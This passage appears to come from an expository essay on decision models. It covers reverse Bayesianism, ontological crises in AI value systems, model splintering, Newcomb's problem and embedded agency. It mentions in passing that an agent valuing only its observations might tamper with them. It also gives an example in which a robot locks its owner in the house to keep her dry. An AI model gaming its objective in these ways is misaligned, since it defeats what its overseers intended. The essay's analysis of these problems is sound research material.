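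This is reasonable if the old outcomes already include everything she cares about, but it fails for coarse labels. The value of "wet" fell from 4 to 0 when the commuter remembered her laptop, although her attitude to damp sleeves hadn't changed. A discovery can also change what a person wants. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, notes that he and a colleague tested the assumption of stable risk preferences in 2017 and could not reject it. But the participants discovered only that some lotteries had additional outcomes, and he thinks reverse Bayesianism is less plausible for transformative experiences and ideas.

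### What the rule leaves open

The rule doesn't determine the probability of hail. Karni and Vierø reply that Savage's theory doesn't prescribe a person's initial probabilities either. Both theories derive probabilities from her preferences, which in Karni and Vierø's case are preferences among acts in the enlarged problem. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the range of permissible new probabilities.

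Because the new numbers are so loosely constrained, an observer can infer little about the commuter's next choice from her old one. Suppose hail has a utility of −2 if she leaves her umbrella at home, because it would bruise her, and −12 if she carries it, because it would also wreck the umbrella. Carrying it then scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−12) = 6, and leaving it scores 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−2) = 6.1. She now leaves it at home, although none of the old ratios or utilities has changed. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on the original paper, Chambers and Hayashi (2018) prove that new outcomes in Karni and Vierø's model can reverse preferences among the available acts in any way, even if an observer knows exactly how the person ranks the outcomes. Schipper attributes this to how the model constructs states, not to the ratio rule.

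A person who suspects that her table is incomplete would like to know when the gap doesn't matter. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give conditions under which she would still approve of her choice if she looked back with full awareness but without knowing how things had turned out. Let u be the utility from the matters she considers and v the utility from those she overlooks. Her total utility must have the form

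U = u + v + k × u × v

where k is a constant and both 1 + k × u and 1 + k × v are always positive. The events she overlooks must also be independent of the events she considers. If k = 0, the two parts simply add up, and the act with the highest average u is best whatever happens to v. Otherwise the formula implies

1 + k × U = (1 + k × u) × (1 + k × v)

and independence lets us average the two factors separately, so the act with the highest average u is again best. Money meets the first condition for someone with constant absolute risk aversion, the same special form of utility that protects people from the costs of narrow bracketing. Hail doesn't meet it, because what hail does to the commuter depends on whether she is carrying an umbrella. Her table could safely leave out a lottery ticket in a drawer, at least if she has this attitude to risk and the draw has nothing to do with the weather.

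### Discoveries that change the ratios

The ratio rule is controversial. Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) gives two examples that look alike when written down but call for different answers.

In one example, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord who also lives in the flat. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and give the other tenant some probability, for example 0.4 each for Bob and the landlord and 0.2 for the other tenant. But the probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 0.5, when Bob was the only tenant you knew of, to 0.6, so its ratio to the landlord's probability changes. If you kept that ratio as well, "landlord" and "tenant" would each stay at 0.5,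 Bob would also need 0.5 to match the landlord, and the other tenant's probability would be 0.

In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you assign heads and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This time heads and tails should stay at 0.5 each, and the probability you give to Stonehenge should come only from "lion", so the ratio of heads to "lion" changes.

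A natural repair is to apply the rule only when the new possibility has no bearing on the two old ones being compared. Mahtani considers a version of this by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, which exempts a pair of old propositions if the discovery is evidence for one over the other. This version gives the right answer for the flat, but for the coin it requires heads and "lion" to stay equally probable, because both are incompatible with Stonehenge. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, heads and the lion get 0.45 each, which would give a fair coin a 0.55 chance of landing tails. Since the two cases have the same form, Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction can handle both.

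Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that splitting a possibility can also change the ratios. In their example, someone wonders whether the film at her local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that its language might be easy or difficult, and she expects it to be easy because she thinks the owner is simple-minded. She associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller seems more likely than before. The new distinction connects two things she already believed, though no possibility has been added and she has learned nothing new about the cinema.

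One defense of the rule is that "the singer is a tenant" expresses a different proposition once the person becomes aware of other tenants, so there is no old ratio to preserve. Mahtani answers that if every discovery changed all the propositions, the rule would never apply to anything. Another defense divides the change into two steps. The other tenant first gets a probability of zero, with all the ratios staying the same, and ordinary learning then raises that probability. But Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, and Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step is unmotivated, since nothing new has happened for the person to learn from.

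*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) proposes a more promising approach with two steps. A person first revises her picture of the possibilities, then extends her probabilities to it. For the coin, she could decide in the first step that her 0.5 belonged to tails and that the lion was just one way for tails to look. Keeping the ratios in the second step would then give the right answer. This seems a good description of what a sensible person does, but the answer now depends mostly on the first step, which requires her to know something about coins and flats.

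Mahtani thinks this knowledge was there all along, in the form of dispositions. Suppose you turn on the kitchen tap, the shower runs cold, and a stranger shouts that he and Bob are tenants and have rights. You would be mildly surprised if this happened on your first visit to what looks like communal accommodation, but astonished if it happened in the small flat of two close friends who tell you all their news. The possibility of another tenant had not occurred to you in either case, so your different reactions are hard to explain if you had no attitude towards it.

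De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* likewise defends orthodox Bayesianism by treating every discovery as a split. On this view, the commuter's table always had a column for "something else", and hail was split off from it. The usual objection is that nobody can assign a probability to a possibility she can't describe, but past surprises sometimes provide one. Schipper describes an agent who expects to draw a red ball from an urn with probability 1/2, a blue one with probability 1/4 and a new colour with probability 1/4. After she draws a green ball, she divides the 1/4 for new colours into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for colours still unseen, and leaves red and blue unchanged. The column also needs a utility, and Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to assign one to outcomes that the agent can't yet imagine. This utility is harder to estimate than a frequency, because she may know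 how often she will be surprised without knowing whether the surprises will be pleasant.

Schipper also shows that an agent can follow the ratio rule and still appear to break it. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident that rain and dry weather are equally likely and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the view that rain is twice as likely. She acts on whichever view she finds most probable. She then becomes aware of wind and finds 100 ways to extend the first view but only one way to extend the second. Each of the 100 gets 0.99 per cent, so the extension of the second view, with 1 per cent, is now the most probable, and she starts treating rain as twice as likely as dry weather. This depends on her choosing one view and ignoring the rest. If she averaged over all of them, her probability of rain would stay at about 0.502.

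The ratio rule is therefore sound when a discovery has no bearing on the relative likelihood of the old possibilities. Whether hail is such a discovery depends on what the commuter knows about weather. If reading about hail reminds her that it is storm season, she should raise the probability of rain relative to dry weather, so 0.27 is too low.

### Ontological crises

In all these cases the old possibilities survive in some form, but a new model may contain none of them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. It now predicts better but can no longer tell which states are good. De Blanc calls this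 an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

The agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its observations, which stay the same whichever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because such an agent might tamper with its observations, as the commuter's robot did with the sensor. Instead, he looks for a systematic way to translate the utility function into the new model.

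His procedure applies to finite models. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a hidden state, and the agent receives an observation. For each act x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation given the new state. The old model has tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.

The translation is a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state n is then the average

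U(n) = Σ φ(s | n) × U(s)

over the old states s. De Blanc requires that φ depend only on the structure of the two models and not on what anyone calls the states. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so.

To find φ, he introduces a second map, ψ, which goes from old states to new ones. Suppose the agent wants to predict what an act will do in the new model. It could translate its present state into the old model with φ, work out the effect of the act there, and translate the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, this detour gives nearly the same prediction as the new model. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and both models should lead the agent to expect the same observations. Write D(P ‖ Q) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the probabilities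 Q approximate the probabilities P, which is zero when they are equal. The procedure then chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the sum covers every act x, and writing tables next to each other means applying them in turn, starting from the right.

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor it believes is four places long. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, found several maps that no small change would improve, and kept the best. The first three columns of the table show the corridor and this map. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third of the four places.

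| Place in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

With this map, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, which is surely what its designer wanted. De Blanc adds that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true for the ends of the corridor, but the middle place of the five returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

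He describes the method as ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones. It covers only finite models with the same acts and observations, and it becomes impractical to compute for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

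### Why preserving predictions is not enough

The last column of the table shows a more basic difficulty. In the old corridor, the third place was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor these are different places, the third and the fourth. The map gives the fourth place the full value and the third about half. If the designer put a charging point two steps from the left end, the agent will now walk past it. Nothing in either model could prevent this, because the models describe how the agent moves and what it sees, not why anyone wanted it to stand in the third place.

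The woman with the saucer of milk is a simple case of the problem. Suppose her old model has two states, "ghost content" and "ghost hungry". Putting out milk leads to "ghost content" and an empty saucer, and putting out none leads to "ghost hungry" and scratching noises at night. The robot's model has the states "cat fed" and "cat hungry", with the same causes and the same signs. Because the two models have exactly the same structure, de Blanc's requirements force the map to pair "cat fed" with "ghost content" and give it the same utility. The map preserves every prediction, but it doesn't account for the woman's reason for caring about the ghost, which she may have taken to be her grandmother.

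The procedure can also fail to settle which utilities the new states should get. Suppose a collector values an original painting but not a perfect forgery, and no act or observation in her model distinguishes the two. If her new model contains the same pair of states, a map that swaps them fits exactly as well as one that doesn't, so a search based only on predictions could just as easily give the forgery the original's utility.

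### Other ways to carry values over

Demski's proposal to value events instead of complete worlds treats the ghost differently. "The ghost is content" stays in the woman's language and keeps its utility, but she now thinks it is almost certainly false. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, its contribution to the value of putting out milk shrinks with its probability, so she stops putting it out unless she also cares about the cat. This works because she still understands the old proposition and can deny it. "The atoms here are moving at a certain average speed" is harder to handle, because quantum physics doesn't make it plainly false. Jeffrey's rule requires the proposition's utility to be the average over the quantum states in which it is true, but someone still has to decide which states those are.

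The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested in 2020 that an agent should look for cases where such decisions are needed. He calls it "model splintering" when an agent moves to a new model and its old concepts, or the goals defined by them, no longer have a single clear meaning. The agent can keep using a concept wherever its possible readings still agree, but it should notice when they disagree and then act cautiously or ask for guidance. In the longer corridor, "two steps from the left" and "one step from the right" refer to different places, so the agent should ask which one its designer meant before it sets off. The idea assumes that the agent can list the plausible readings and that someone is available to answer. Armstrong offers a formal way to compare imperfect models and a research programme, but he does not prove that an agent would detect every case.

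Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) avoids translation by defining the utility function over computations, which no change in physical theory can remove. Utility depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both the physical world and the results of computations, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform uses the hypothesis to derive which programs the physical world is running. An agent can replace atoms with quantum fields and keep its utility function, because under either theory it can ask whether a given program is running. If the woman valued the ghost's mind, she would find that nothing runs it, and she would not transfer that value to the cat's mind, because it is a different program.

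The approach assumes that everything that matters can be expressed as a computation, which is more plausible for the commuter's discomfort than for the state of her coat. The theory also requires that running another program never makes the world worse, so the agent could not prefer an empty universe to one containing only a mind in agony. Most people would find that hard to accept. Kosoy's results establish mathematical properties of the theory but don't provide a method that a real robot could run.

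Wentworth and David Lorell instead asked in 2025 when a translation between hidden variables is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables. Suppose there are two observations, X₁ and X₂. Let Λ be a hidden variable in the woman's model and M one in the robot's. Λ is certain to be a function of M, so that anyone who knows M can work out Λ, if two conditions hold:

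- Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.
- Once M is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. We can calculate Λ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. For any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent too. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Λ has a single value for each value of M.

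A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions within its own model. If each agent has one, the agents can translate in both directions. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of this result in which the conditions hold only approximately, and show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

Suppose that on some nights the saucer empties and the stairs creak, and on other nights neither happens. The woman can infer "the ghost came" from either sign. In the robot's model, the cat's visits explain why the signs go together. "The ghost came" is then a function of "the cat came", so the robot can tell exactly which nights she means. De Blanc's search could not guarantee this. The theorem does, but only if the two models make the same predictions, and people usually change their model because the old one predicted badly. The theorem also gives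 no guarantee for a variable that leaves fewer traces, such as whether the ghost was pleased with the milk. Even when the translation is exact, the robot would still have to ask the woman whether she wants the cat fed.

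## Leaving the agent and other agents out of the modelled world

The commuter's umbrella has no effect on the weather. Savage's format relies on this kind of separation between act and state, because it treats the state as fixed and the act as determining only which outcome follows from that state. But some acts change the state, and others are evidence about it. A table that omits these connections can lead to a bad choice even if every label refers to the right thing and every cell has the correct value.

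### When the states depend on the acts

Joyce's 1999 book on causal decision theory gives the example of a driver who parks in a rough neighbourhood. A man offers to "protect" her car for $10. She has heard that people who refuse come back to a smashed windscreen, which costs $400 to replace, and that people who pay find their cars intact. She might draw up this table, in dollars:

| | Windscreen smashed | Windscreen intact |
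|---|---|---|
| Pay | −410 | −10 |
| Refuse | −400 | 0 |

Refusing is $10 better in both columns. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another if it is better in every state, and they usually take this as a conclusive reason to choose the dominant act. Adding probabilities doesn't change the result. If p is the probability of a smashed windscreen, paying has an expected value of −10 − 400p and refusing has one of −400p, so refusing is $10 better whatever p is. But if she refuses, her windscreen will be smashed, and she will save $10 and lose $400.

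All four numbers are correct, but the columns are wrong because what happens to the windscreen depends on whether she pays. Joyce's *Decision Theory* (2005), an encyclopedia article, requires that in a well-formed problem the agent doesn't believe she can causally influence the state. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also requires the states to be independent of the acts.

One repair is to give each row its own probabilities, as Jeffrey's theory allows. If the rumours are reliable, the windscreen is certain to survive if she pays and to be broken if she refuses, so paying scores −10 and refusing −400. The other repair keeps one probability per column but redefines each state to describe how the man would respond to each act.

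| | He smashes it only if she refuses | He smashes it anyway | He leaves it alone anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −10 | −410 | −10 |
| Refuse | −400 | −400 | 0 |

Neither act now dominates. Paying is $390 better in the first column and $10 worse in the others, so if q is the probability of the first column, she should pay when 390q is more than 10(1 − q), or when q is above 0.025. Even a small chance that the threat is real can therefore justify paying. David Lewis based his version of causal decision theory on states of this kind, which he called dependency hypotheses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, each one specifies completely how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now.

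Jeffrey worried that people might not always be able to find states of the world that are independent of their choices. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum works through Jeffrey's example in a draft textbook chapter. A nation is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same. War is worth −100 with the weapons and −50 without them, and peace is worth 0 with them and 50 without them. Disarming is therefore 50 better whether there is war or peace. But a believer in deterrence might put the chance of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms. Arming then has an expected utility of −10, and disarming −30. Someone who puts the chance of war at 0.5 either way gets −50 for arming and 0 for disarming, and so favours disarming. The two assign the same utilities but different probabilities of war given each choice, and a table of utilities alone doesn't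 show those probabilities.

### Two kinds of dependence

The driver's payment both protects the windscreen and is evidence that it will survive. In Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969, an act is evidence for a state that it can't affect. A predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. She has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Whichever you choose, you are 90 per cent confident that she predicted it.

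If the states are the contents of the closed box, taking both boxes dominates, because it brings $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. But we can also divide the possibilities by whether the prediction is correct:

| | Prediction correct (0.9) | Prediction wrong (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

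The states in each table are independent by one side's standard. Evidential decision theorists, who follow Jeffrey's formula, count a state as independent if learning which act you chose would leave its probability unchanged. The states "correct" and "wrong" pass this test and the contents of the box fail it, so evidential theorists generally take one box. Causal decision theorists, who take both boxes, count a state as independent if your act can't bring it about. The contents of the box pass this test, since the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. The states "correct" and "wrong" fail it, because once the contents are settled, your choice determines whether the prediction is correct.

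Each side can also work with the other's columns, provided it uses its own probabilities in every row. Their disagreement is therefore about whether the probabilities should reflect what an act indicates or only what it causes, not about which columns to use. Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box usually leave richer, and causal theorists answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial reconciliation, on which it is rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but still irrational to take one box when the time comes. Anyone who simplifies such a choice has to take a side before filling in the table.

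### The agent inside her own model

Newcomb's problem is possible because the agent's choice is an event in the world that other people can predict and she can learn from. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* sets two requirements for a model that treats the agent as part of the physical world. Richness requires the model to contain every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including ones about herself, such as "I will carry the umbrella". Austerity requires it to contain only what she thinks is possible.

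Savage's framework fails both. It assigns probabilities to states and treats acts as a separate kind of thing, so the commuter has no degree of belief that she will carry the umbrella. It also requires her to rank acts she considers impossible, such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

The Jeffrey-Bolker framework meets both requirements. Because it treats acts as propositions, the agent can represent herself as she represents anything else. She never has to rank the act with the aliens, and every proposition in her model except the contradiction has a probability above zero. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* distinguishes this framework from any rule for choosing, and both camps in Newcomb's problem can use it.

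A comment on the post objects that Savage's framework can be rich too, if we stretch the definition of a state. The commuter could add "I carry the umbrella" to her states. But then one cell of her table would combine that state with the act of leaving the umbrella at home. This would break the usual convention, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no state may rule out any act. She could more easily add facts that only make an act likely, such as being in a cautious mood.

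AIXI, the theoretical agent behind the delusion-box results, also fails the richness requirement. It considers every computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments can contain an exact copy of it. It uses one procedure to predict its observations and another to plan its actions. A real robot isn't so cleanly divided, because the rain it is trying to predict can also make its processor overheat.

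### Probabilities for one's own acts

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think that richness asks for too much. They object that a person who is deciding freely should not assign probabilities to her own options. Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of a state given an act, which he defines as

P(state | act) = P(state and act) / P(act)

If Spohn and Levi are right, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this ratio is undefined because its denominator is.

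One argument for leaving the agent's probabilities for her own choices out of the model is that a bet on a choice can change her reasons for making it. In the commuter's original table, carrying the umbrella scores 8 and leaving it scores 7. If someone offers her a bet worth 2 to her if she leaves it at home, leaving scores 9 minus the price of the bet, so she will pay any price below 1 and then leave the umbrella behind. An analyst who divides that price by the prize concludes that she gave leaving a probability of 0.5. If the prize is 10, she will pay up to 9, and he concludes that the probability was 0.9. Neither figure measures what she expected to do.

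Levi's other argument is that an agent can't predict her own choice while she is deliberating. Suppose the commuter knows her own beliefs and values and is sure that she will do whatever scores best. Once she works out that carrying the umbrella scores best, she is certain that she will carry it. Leaving it is then no longer a real possibility for her, so she has nothing left to choose between. The same tension appears in Demski's button example, where the agent would have given pressing on the first day a probability of 1 from the start, not 1/4, if it had foreseen its own reasoning.

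The argument from bets is the weaker of the two, because a person may have a degree of belief that bets can't measure, as the husband in Aumann's letter did about his wife's survival. The commuter may choose a smaller bag because she thinks she will probably carry the umbrella. Levi's argument is harder to answer, but it concerns an agent who has finished deliberating. Until then, she can be unsure what she will do. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes how Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells used such self-predictions.

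Titelbaum's example of a third cocktail illustrates their idea. People with addictive personalities are more likely to order one and also more likely to take up smoking, though the drink doesn't cause the smoking. Under Jeffrey's formula, the drink seems to be a bad choice because ordering it would be bad news about the drinker's personality. Eells replies that her personality can affect her order only through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows how much she wants the drink and can anticipate what she will order, she learns nothing more by ordering it, so she may as well have it. By similar reasoning, Eells concluded that an evidential theorist should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. His reply works only if she can predict her own choice, which Levi and Spohn forbid.

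Someone who accepts their objection can still make decisions. Causal decision theory allows probabilities for acts but doesn't need them, so the driver can use her three-column table without any opinion about whether she will pay. She could also treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Titelbaum describes a dinner guest who is 75 per cent confident that his host will serve beef if he brings red wine. He can have that degree of confidence before he has any idea which bottle he will bring.

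### Acts the agent is certain not to perform

If the commuter becomes certain that she will carry the umbrella, "I leave it at home" has a probability of zero, so her austere model leaves it out. She can then no longer ask how the day would have gone without the umbrella.

When a reader raised the problem of such counterfactual questions, a reply on behalf of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* described the restriction as an advantage. In the reply's example, someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one with $100 in it and one with nothing, and learns after each choice what was in both. When she says "I should have gone into room B", the useful part of her thought concerns the next pair of rooms, which may be arranged in the same way. This explains regret over recurring choices well, but it helps less with a person who faces a choice once and must compare her options before acting.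 The reply concedes that it can't reinterpret every counterfactual in this way.

Leaving an act out of the model can also make the decision for the agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes Eve, an evidential theorist who receives a letter demanding money from a reliable predictor. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: her house has termites, or she will pay. Once she has the letter, paying is strong evidence that she has no termites, so she pays, though the money can't affect the termites. She pays even if she already expects to, and refuses only if her probability of paying is exactly zero, so that she can't consider it. But then whoever set that probability made the choice for her. The paper credits Joyce with the point that a theory that needs this sort of help can't be the correct account of rational choice.

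### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about itself by logical proof can choose a plainly worse option because it can't compare an act it won't perform with the alternatives. Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss the standard example, the five-and-ten problem, in *Embedded Agency*, their survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of their own environment.

A program can take either $5 or $10, and it receives whatever it takes. It knows its own code and the code of its world. It spends a fixed time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. One statement of this form, S, is "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

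1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S. Its code then makes it take $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true whatever follows, so the second half of S is also true. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The program's own proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it can prove this too.
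5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can prove S itself.

So, given enough time, the program finds a proof of S and takes $5. It has made no logical error. It can also prove "if I take $10, I get $10" by reading the code of its world. This doesn't contradict S, because together the two statements imply only that the program won't take $10, which is true. But the program uses S to predict what would happen if it took the $10, and S is useless for that purpose.

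One known repair adds a rule called "playing chicken". Before its main search, the program looks for a proof that it will not take one of the sums, and if it finds one, it takes that sum. A proof that it won't take $10 would therefore make it take $10. If its proof system proves only true statements, the search can't find such a proof. A proof of S, combined with the code of the world, would supply one, so the search can't find a proof of S either, and the program takes the $10. The repair blocks this mistake but doesn't give a general account of what would follow from an act that an agent doesn't perform. Demski and Garrabrant leave that as an open problem.

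The table in Savage's format avoids the difficulty. It would list $5 in one row and $10 in the other, with no reference to the program's code, because someone outside the problem has already worked out what each act would bring.

### Who the players are

The standard model of a game also assumes that someone has already identified the players, the acts open to each, and how much each player values every combination of acts. When Ann left the mirror out of her model, she was wrong about what Bob could see, but she knew that he was playing and wanted to win. Outside card games, a person often has to find out who the other players are and what they want.

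Suppose the driver parks instead beside a machine that sells tickets for $10 and automatically fines cars without one $400. Her table is the same as before. She can treat the man like the machine, as a part of the environment that reacts in a fixed way, and get the right answer as long as his reaction is fixed. The difference between them matters if she can influence him. He might leave her windscreen alone if she told him that she had called the police, which would have no effect on the machine.

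To model the man as a player, she needs to know what he wants. Suppose the risk of arrest for smashing a windscreen is as bad for him as losing 5. If he cares only about tonight's money, he gains nothing by carrying out his threat after she refuses, so she should refuse. If a smashed windscreen will frighten other drivers into paying him another 20 this week, he gains 15 by carrying it out, so she should pay. If he works for a gang that punishes collectors who let people off, the gang is the player she needs to understand, but it may not have a utility function, just as Bales's board of directors didn't.

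Listing two players also assumes that each can choose separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two people does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. For example, each might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while if only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers players who are psychological twins and know that they think alike. If they are certain to choose alike, the results 0 and 4 never occur. An evidential theorist then compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. A causal theorist still refuses, since one twin's choice has no effect on the other's. The usual table lists all four combinations in the same way and omits the fact that the players are twins.

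For an artificial agent, identifying the players is also an engineering problem. The agent would have to work out which pixels in a camera image belong to something with aims, where one such thing ends and another begins, and whether a company or a crowd counts as one player or many.

Some strategies don't require a model of the other player. In 1993, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied Pavlov, a strategy for repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. A player who uses it repeats her last act if it earned 3 or 4 and switches if it earned 0 or 1, so she needs to know only her own payoffs. If two such players are cooperating and one refuses by mistake, both refuse in the next round, earn 1 each, and go back to cooperating. But against someone who never cooperates, a Pavlov player alternates between cooperating and refusing and averages 0.5 a round, while refusing every time would earn 1. To avoid that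 loss, she would have to recognise what kind of opponent she has.

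## What a simplified problem is used for, and the standard each use sets

The commuter uses her table to decide whether to take an umbrella. Other people use equally simple problems to test theories of rationality, to understand why a market fails, or to tell a machine what to aim for. Each use has its own standard, so an omission that is harmless in one can be serious in another.

### Four uses of a simple model

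A table used for advice on a real choice has to rank the best available act first, or one nearly as good. It can leave out anything that affects all the acts equally. Suppose the commuter's train is often late, which lowers her utility by 3 points on an average day whether or not she has an umbrella. Leaving the delays out of her table doesn't change which act ranks first.

Suppose she gives the same utilities to a robot and lets it find its own ways of keeping her dry. One wet morning it locks the front door until the rain stops. She arrives dry and with her hands free, an outcome worth 10 in her table, but she is three hours late, which the table doesn't count. She could safely leave out lateness only because neither of the two acts in her table affected when she arrived. Designers who specify what an artificial agent should pursue have to give a suitable value to everything the agent might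 bring about, including results a commuter would never think of causing. They can leave out the probability of rain, because the robot can look up the forecast. A table used for advice has to include that probability, because the best act depends on it.

Philosophers also invent choices to test theories of rationality. A case like Newcomb's problem must specify every fact on which the rival theories' verdicts depend, such as whether the choice can affect what is in the boxes. It can leave out nearly everything else, because the case contains only what is stipulated. Buchak relied on this when she treated the prizes in the Allais gambles as final. A financial adviser whose client really faced those gambles would have to consider the rest of the client's life.

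Economists often build a model to understand a type of situation. In 1970, George Akerlof used one to show how a market for used cars can collapse when only the sellers know which cars are bad. Suppose a car is worth anything from 0 to 10,000 euros to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 6,000 euros, only owners who value their cars below that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of 3,000 euros to their owners and 4,500 to buyers, so nobody should pay 6,000. The same happens at any price p up to 10,000, because the cars on offer are worth an average of 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. At higher prices every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 7,500 to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

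A model like this has to show correctly how hidden quality causes the market to collapse. Its numbers needn't match any actual market, and it can leave out warranties and dealers' reputations. But someone deciding whether to buy a particular used car with a two-year warranty has to consider them, or she will conclude that she should never buy a used car.

### Approximations and their errors

One way to defend a false model is to treat it as an approximation and ask how large its error is. The 2e rule does this for tables with coarse outcomes. In 1953, Milton Friedman defended economics this way, arguing that false assumptions about individuals don't matter if the conclusions about markets are accurate enough. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) note in *Economic Models as Analogies* that economists now study individual behaviour much more than they did then. This makes Friedman's defence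 harder to use, because a false claim about individuals may now be one of the conclusions.

The standard is clear, but applying it requires some independent information about the true value and a judgment of how much error the use allows. The commuter can get both by keeping a record of her wet walks. Akerlof's model does badly by this standard. It implies that no used cars are sold, but people buy millions of them every year. Economists still think they learned something from it.

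### Models as analogies

Gilboa and colleagues explain this by suggesting that economists often use a model as a theoretical case rather than a general rule, and reason from it by analogy as they would from a historical episode. Someone making a prediction collects experiments, statistics, past events and theoretical models, and weights each by how closely it resembles her problem.

Gilboa and colleagues use the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If he refuses, neither gets anything. If both care only about money, the first player should offer the smallest possible amount and the second should accept it. In experiments, people behave differently. These results refute the model if it is meant as a general rule, but not if it is meant as one case to compare with others. Someone who wants to predict a real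 negotiation then has to ask whether it is more like the model or the experiments. Gilboa and colleagues would have her consider who the players are, how much money is involved and how long they have to decide.

This account also gives a reason to keep models simple. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, workers choose how much education to get as a signal of their ability. A student who knows the model can explain why a lawyer who is new in town signs a five-year lease when a six-month lease costs the same. Only a good lawyer can expect enough clients to make the long lease worthwhile, so signing it also signals ability. Adding scholarships, different kinds of college and people who enrol out of boredom would have made the model more realistic, but the student would have been less likely to see its resemblance to the lease.

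Gilboa and colleagues turn this into a mathematical argument. They represent a problem as a set of objects, such as people and goods, and a set of statements that are true or false of them, such as "i owns a" or "i prefers b to a". An analogy matches each object in the model with a different object in the real problem. It is perfect if every statement has the same truth value for the matched objects. With k objects in the model and n in the real problem, the number of possible matchings is

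n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1)

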